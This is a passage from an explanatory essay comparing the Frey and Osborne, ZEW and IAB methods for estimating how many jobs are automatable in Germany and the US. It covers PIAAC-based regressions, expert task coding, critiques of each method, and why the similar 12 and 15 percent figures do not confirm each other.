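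In a statement to a Bundestag commission on vocational training, IAB (2019) also found no sign that technological progress was reducing total employment nationally, although it was shifting jobs between industries and occupations. Kropp and Dengler cite a projection in which digital technology destroys 1.5 million German jobs by 2035 and creates the same number.

These results count against reading a high substitution potential as a prediction of job losses. They cover little of the effect of generative AI, which few German firms were using before 2024. They also do not test whether the coders judged correctly which tasks machines could do, because employment depends on what firms do as well as on what is technically possible. A warehouse may hire helpers because they cost less than robots, or because orders grow faster than robots save labour. An occupation may also grow more slowly because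 demand for its products is weak.

The number of warehouse helpers could have risen just as much if the coders had been wrong and no machine could do the helpers' work. To test a score, someone would have to check whether a machine does each task without a person in at least one actual workplace.

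## How do ZEW's task-based estimates differ from IAB's?

ZEW's researchers agreed with IAB that machines take over tasks, not occupations. But they kept Frey and Osborne's probabilities and used a survey to adjust them to what each worker does, rather than assessing which tasks a machine could do. Bonin and colleagues did this for Germany and the United States in the second half of their report. A year later Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn extended the method to 21 countries in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*.

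### How ZEW gives each worker a probability

The survey is PIAAC, in which the OECD tests adults' reading, arithmetic and problem solving and asks how often they do tasks such as selling, presenting or negotiating at work. The questions are the same in every country, so researchers can compare a German clerk's answers with an American's.

ZEW converted the answers into shares of working time. A task that a worker did less than monthly got the value 1/30, one done less than weekly got 1/7, and more frequent tasks got higher values. ZEW then divided each value by the worker's total. BERUFENET has nothing comparable, but these shares are rough because the answers only show how often workers do a task. Someone who sells for ten minutes every day gives the same answer as someone who sells all day.

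The estimate then takes four steps:

1. ZEW gives each American worker in PIAAC the Frey and Osborne probabilities for that worker's occupation. PIAAC records only broad occupational groups, of which the international classification has 43, so a worker usually gets several candidate probabilities. At first they all count equally.
2. A regression relates the probabilities to the workers' tasks and other characteristics. It produces one predicted probability per worker, always between 0 and 1.
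3. ZEW gives more weight to the candidates that are closer to the prediction and runs the regression again, until the weights stop changing.
4. ZEW applies the final equation to workers in other countries.

For the third step, Arntz and colleagues give the weight of candidate j for worker i as

w_ij = f(ŷ_i − y_ij) / (sum of f(ŷ_i − y_ik) over all candidates k)

where y is a candidate probability, ŷ the prediction and f the standard normal density. As printed, this formula changes little. If the prediction is 0.5 and the candidates are 0.95 and 0.35, their weights move from one half each to 0.48 and 0.52.

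In ZEW's final equation, the probability of automation falls most steeply with time spent presenting, reading books, influencing people and programming. It rises with selling, exchanging information and using one's hands. The method is only partly task-based, because the equation also includes age, sex, education, test scores, income and firm size. Two people who do the same tasks therefore get different probabilities if only one has a degree.

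Using the American equation abroad assumes that a given set of tasks is equally automatable everywhere. ZEW's 42 percent estimate depends on the stronger assumption that people in the same occupation do the same work in Germany and the United States.

### The results for 21 countries

On average across the 21 countries, 9 percent of workers had a predicted probability of automation of at least 70 percent. The share was also 9 percent in the United States, and it ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany, Austria and Spain.

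The task-based method also reversed the order of Germany and the United States. When ZEW assessed whole occupations, it put the American share at 49 percent and Germany's at 42. Arntz and colleagues trace Germany's higher task-based share mostly to education. If Germany had the American mix of education levels, its share would be 3.1 points lower, which is almost the whole gap. The American mix of occupations would lower it by only 1.2 points. Some of this education effect may come from how the survey classifies education, since many Germans learn through an apprenticeship what Americans learn at college.

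The share tends to be lower in countries that invest more in information technology. Arntz and colleagues suggest that firms there may already have automated the easier tasks, so a low share does not necessarily mean that a country's work is hard to automate. IAB's scores are ambiguous in the same way.

### Why so few workers exceed 70 percent

ZEW's explanation is that people in supposedly high-risk occupations often do things that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but in a US survey only 24 percent of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whose probability was 92 percent, that share was 4 percent.

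Suppose 100 clerks each have an automation probability of 0.9 and 100 advisers each have a probability of 0.1. In each occupation, some people do mainly paperwork and the others also deal with customers. If the regression uses only this difference, it gives each person the average probability of all the clerks and advisers who do the same kind of work.

| Work | Clerks (0.9) | Advisers (0.1) | Predicted probability |
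|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly paperwork | 40 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Paperwork and customers | 60 | 90 | 0.42 |

All 100 clerks, half of the workforce, are above the cutoff when risk is estimated by occupation. When it is estimated by task, only the 50 people who do mainly paperwork are above it, a quarter of the workforce. The average probability is 0.5 either way. If 20 advisers did mainly paperwork instead of 10, the predicted probability for everyone who does mainly paperwork would fall to 0.63, below the cutoff, and nobody would count as high-risk.

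The share falls in this example because clerks and advisers do similar work. Differences among the clerks alone would not be enough. If bookkeepers differ from each other but still average 0.98, at most 7 percent of them can be at 0.7 or below, since nobody can be above 1. For the share to fall from 47 to 9 percent, the averages for many high-risk occupations must fall a long way. ZEW's result thus implies that Frey and Osborne greatly overestimated the risk in those occupations, which is a stronger claim than that people within them do different things.

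### The three methods compared

ZEW's only information about what machines can do comes from Frey and Osborne. If they misjudged a kind of work, the error carries over into ZEW's estimates for every country. IAB doesn't use Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so their errors don't affect its estimates.

| | Frey and Osborne | ZEW | IAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a rating | Whole occupations | Individual workers' jobs | Core tasks, then occupations |
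| Who judges | Researchers, for 70 occupations | Nobody anew; ZEW reuses Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Three coders, for every task |
| Data on tasks | O\*NET | Workers' answers in PIAAC | BERUFENET |
| Date or horizon | Perhaps a decade or two from 2013 | The same | Technology available in the reference year |
| Meaning of the 70 percent cutoff | Probability that the occupation is automatable | Predicted probability for the worker's job | Share of core tasks that machines could do |
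| Result | 47% (US) | 9% (US), 12% (Germany), 9% (average of 21 countries) | 15% (Germany, 2013), 38% (Germany, 2022) |

ZEW's estimates are also hard to update because they depend on Frey and Osborne. IAB's coders have counted programming as replaceable since 2022, but in ZEW's equation it lowers a worker's probability of automation. ZEW would need new judgements about occupations to change that.

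### Does PIAAC separate risky jobs from safe ones?

IAB objects that PIAAC's occupational groups are too coarse for ZEW's method, which makes high-risk and low-risk jobs seem to involve almost the same tasks. Bonin and colleagues had reported this problem themselves, writing that adjusting the weights improved the matching only to a limited extent because the data showed no clear relationship between tasks and Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

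They treated this as a central finding about work: many people in supposedly risky occupations do much the same things as people in safe ones. That may be true, but the data would look the same if the survey missed the relevant differences, and there are two reasons to suspect that it does miss them. Train and truck drivers belong to the same broad group, although IAB's coders considered only train driving replaceable in 2016. Bonin and colleagues also note that most PIAAC questions are about tasks that are difficult to program, so few could identify routine work.

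The coarse groups also make people in the same occupation look more different than they are. In Germany, the occupational group accounts for only 6 percent of the variation in how much workers influence others, and 46 percent of the variation in long physical work. Bonin and colleagues conclude that people in the same occupation can have very different tasks. But part of the remaining variation is between occupations that PIAAC combines. IAB would capture that part because it distinguishes over a thousand occupation types.

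Whatever its cause, the weak relationship makes the regression pull predictions towards the middle, so fewer workers exceed 70 percent. The estimates of 9 and 12 percent are therefore probably too low, even if one accepts Frey and Osborne's judgements.

The average probability is also surprisingly low. Arntz and colleagues report 38 percent for the United States, while the midpoints of Frey and Osborne's three bands imply an average of about 54 percent. A regression of this kind normally reproduces the average of the values it is fitted to, so the drop probably comes from how ZEW assigned probabilities to workers. One possible cause is that ZEW initially gives equal weight to all American occupations in a broad group, however many people work in them.

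ZEW's explanation in terms of interactive tasks does not fit its own equation very well either. Selling and exchanging information both involve other people, yet both raise the predicted probability. For selling, this is presumably because Frey and Osborne rated salespeople as highly automatable.

### The differences that IAB cannot see

IAB has the opposite problem, because BERUFENET gives everyone in an occupation the same tasks. In *On the measurement of tasks* (2023), Eduard Storm, an economist at the RWI research institute in Essen, examined what such expert data miss. He compared the task shares that Dengler and colleagues had derived from BERUFENET with the answers of 27,777 German workers surveyed in 2012 and 2018.

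Experts and workers largely agree about the average job in an occupation. Across 139 occupational groups, their assessments had a correlation of 0.88 for abstract tasks (analytic and interactive combined) and 0.71 for routine tasks. But these averages predict individual workers' tasks poorly. Where the experts' routine share was 10 percentage points higher, a worker's own routine share was only about 3 points higher.

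The expert data are also more extreme. In the ten most routine occupational groups in BERUFENET, routine tasks make up between 80 and 95 percent of all tasks. In the workers' answers, the ten highest shares are between 59 and 73 percent, and only two groups exceed 70. IAB's substitution potential for 2013 is the share of routine tasks, so far fewer occupations might have passed the cutoff if it had used the workers' answers. But the survey could understate the highest shares, since it covers far fewer activities than BERUFENET and many workers report doing a little of everything.

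Storm finds that when researchers use expert data to estimate how an occupation's tasks affect pay, 26 to 34 percent of the estimated effect reflects differences between individual workers. If IAB had data on individual jobs, its national share could rise or fall, because some workers in an occupation scoring 75 percent would drop below the cutoff and some in an occupation scoring 65 percent would rise above it. Storm's result therefore doesn't show that IAB's substitution potentials are too high by a similar amount.

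### Frey and Osborne's reply and the OECD's second estimate

In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Frey and Osborne responded to the lower estimates. In the version published by the Institute for the Future of Work, they compared their 47 percent estimate with ZEW's 9 percent and a newer OECD figure of 14 percent, and acknowledged that policymakers struggle to make sense of such different results.

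The 14 percent comes from Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, who re-estimated the risk for the OECD in 2018. According to a summary on the blog beSpacific, they too used a skills survey to examine the tasks within each job. Across 32 countries, 14 percent of jobs had at least a 70 percent probability of automation, and another 32 percent had a probability between 50 and 70 percent.

The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) took this to mean that automation may destroy fewer jobs than some analysts suggest. The result also depends heavily on the cutoff, since lowering it from 70 to 50 percent would raise the share from 14 to 46 percent. That would be close to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, but only by coincidence, because they used the 70 percent cutoff.

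Frey defended the original estimate in an interview with the New Statesman. He said the OECD had used the Oxford training data but allowed for differences within occupations, and had not published a single figure showing that these differences explain the lower result. He seems to have meant the 2018 estimate, but the objection also applies to ZEW's. Arntz and colleagues did plot the distribution of probabilities under both methods. Their plot shows that the task-based method moves workers towards the middle, but it doesn't show whether they belong there or the survey is too crude to tell them apart.

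Frey's objection doesn't show that the 47 percent estimate is right, however. Even if weak data partly explain ZEW's low figure, the Oxford researchers may still have misjudged their 70 occupations.

### Why 12 and 15 percent do not confirm each other

For Germany, ZEW's 12 percent is close to IAB's 15 percent for 2013. IAB called the two figures roughly equal, and Arntz and colleagues called them comparable. This similarity does not necessarily mean that two independent methods found the same answer.

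But the two figures measure different things. ZEW's figure covers full automation, a stricter standard than IAB's, which lowers it, but its longer time horizon raises it. These effects could cancel out by coincidence.

The similarity also depends on the year, since nobody would call IAB's 38 percent for 2022 roughly equal to 12.

The two methods also seem to differ in which workers they rate as most exposed. In ZEW's estimates, half of German workers with only lower secondary education are at high risk, compared with 17 percent of those with upper secondary education and almost no university graduates. In IAB's data for 2013, unskilled and skilled occupations had about the same average substitution potential.

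Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2016) report in *Herausforderungen der Digitalisierung für die Zukunft der Arbeitswelt* ("Challenges of digitalisation for the future world of work") that 13 percent of German employees expected machines to do their work within ten years, which they describe as roughly in line with ZEW's 12 percent. Among workers without a vocational qualification, however, 28 percent expected this, while ZEW's method put 53 percent at high risk.

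A better test would be to average ZEW's predictions for each occupational group and compare the averages with IAB's scores for the same groups. If the rankings differed, the similar totals would be very weak evidence that the two methods agree.
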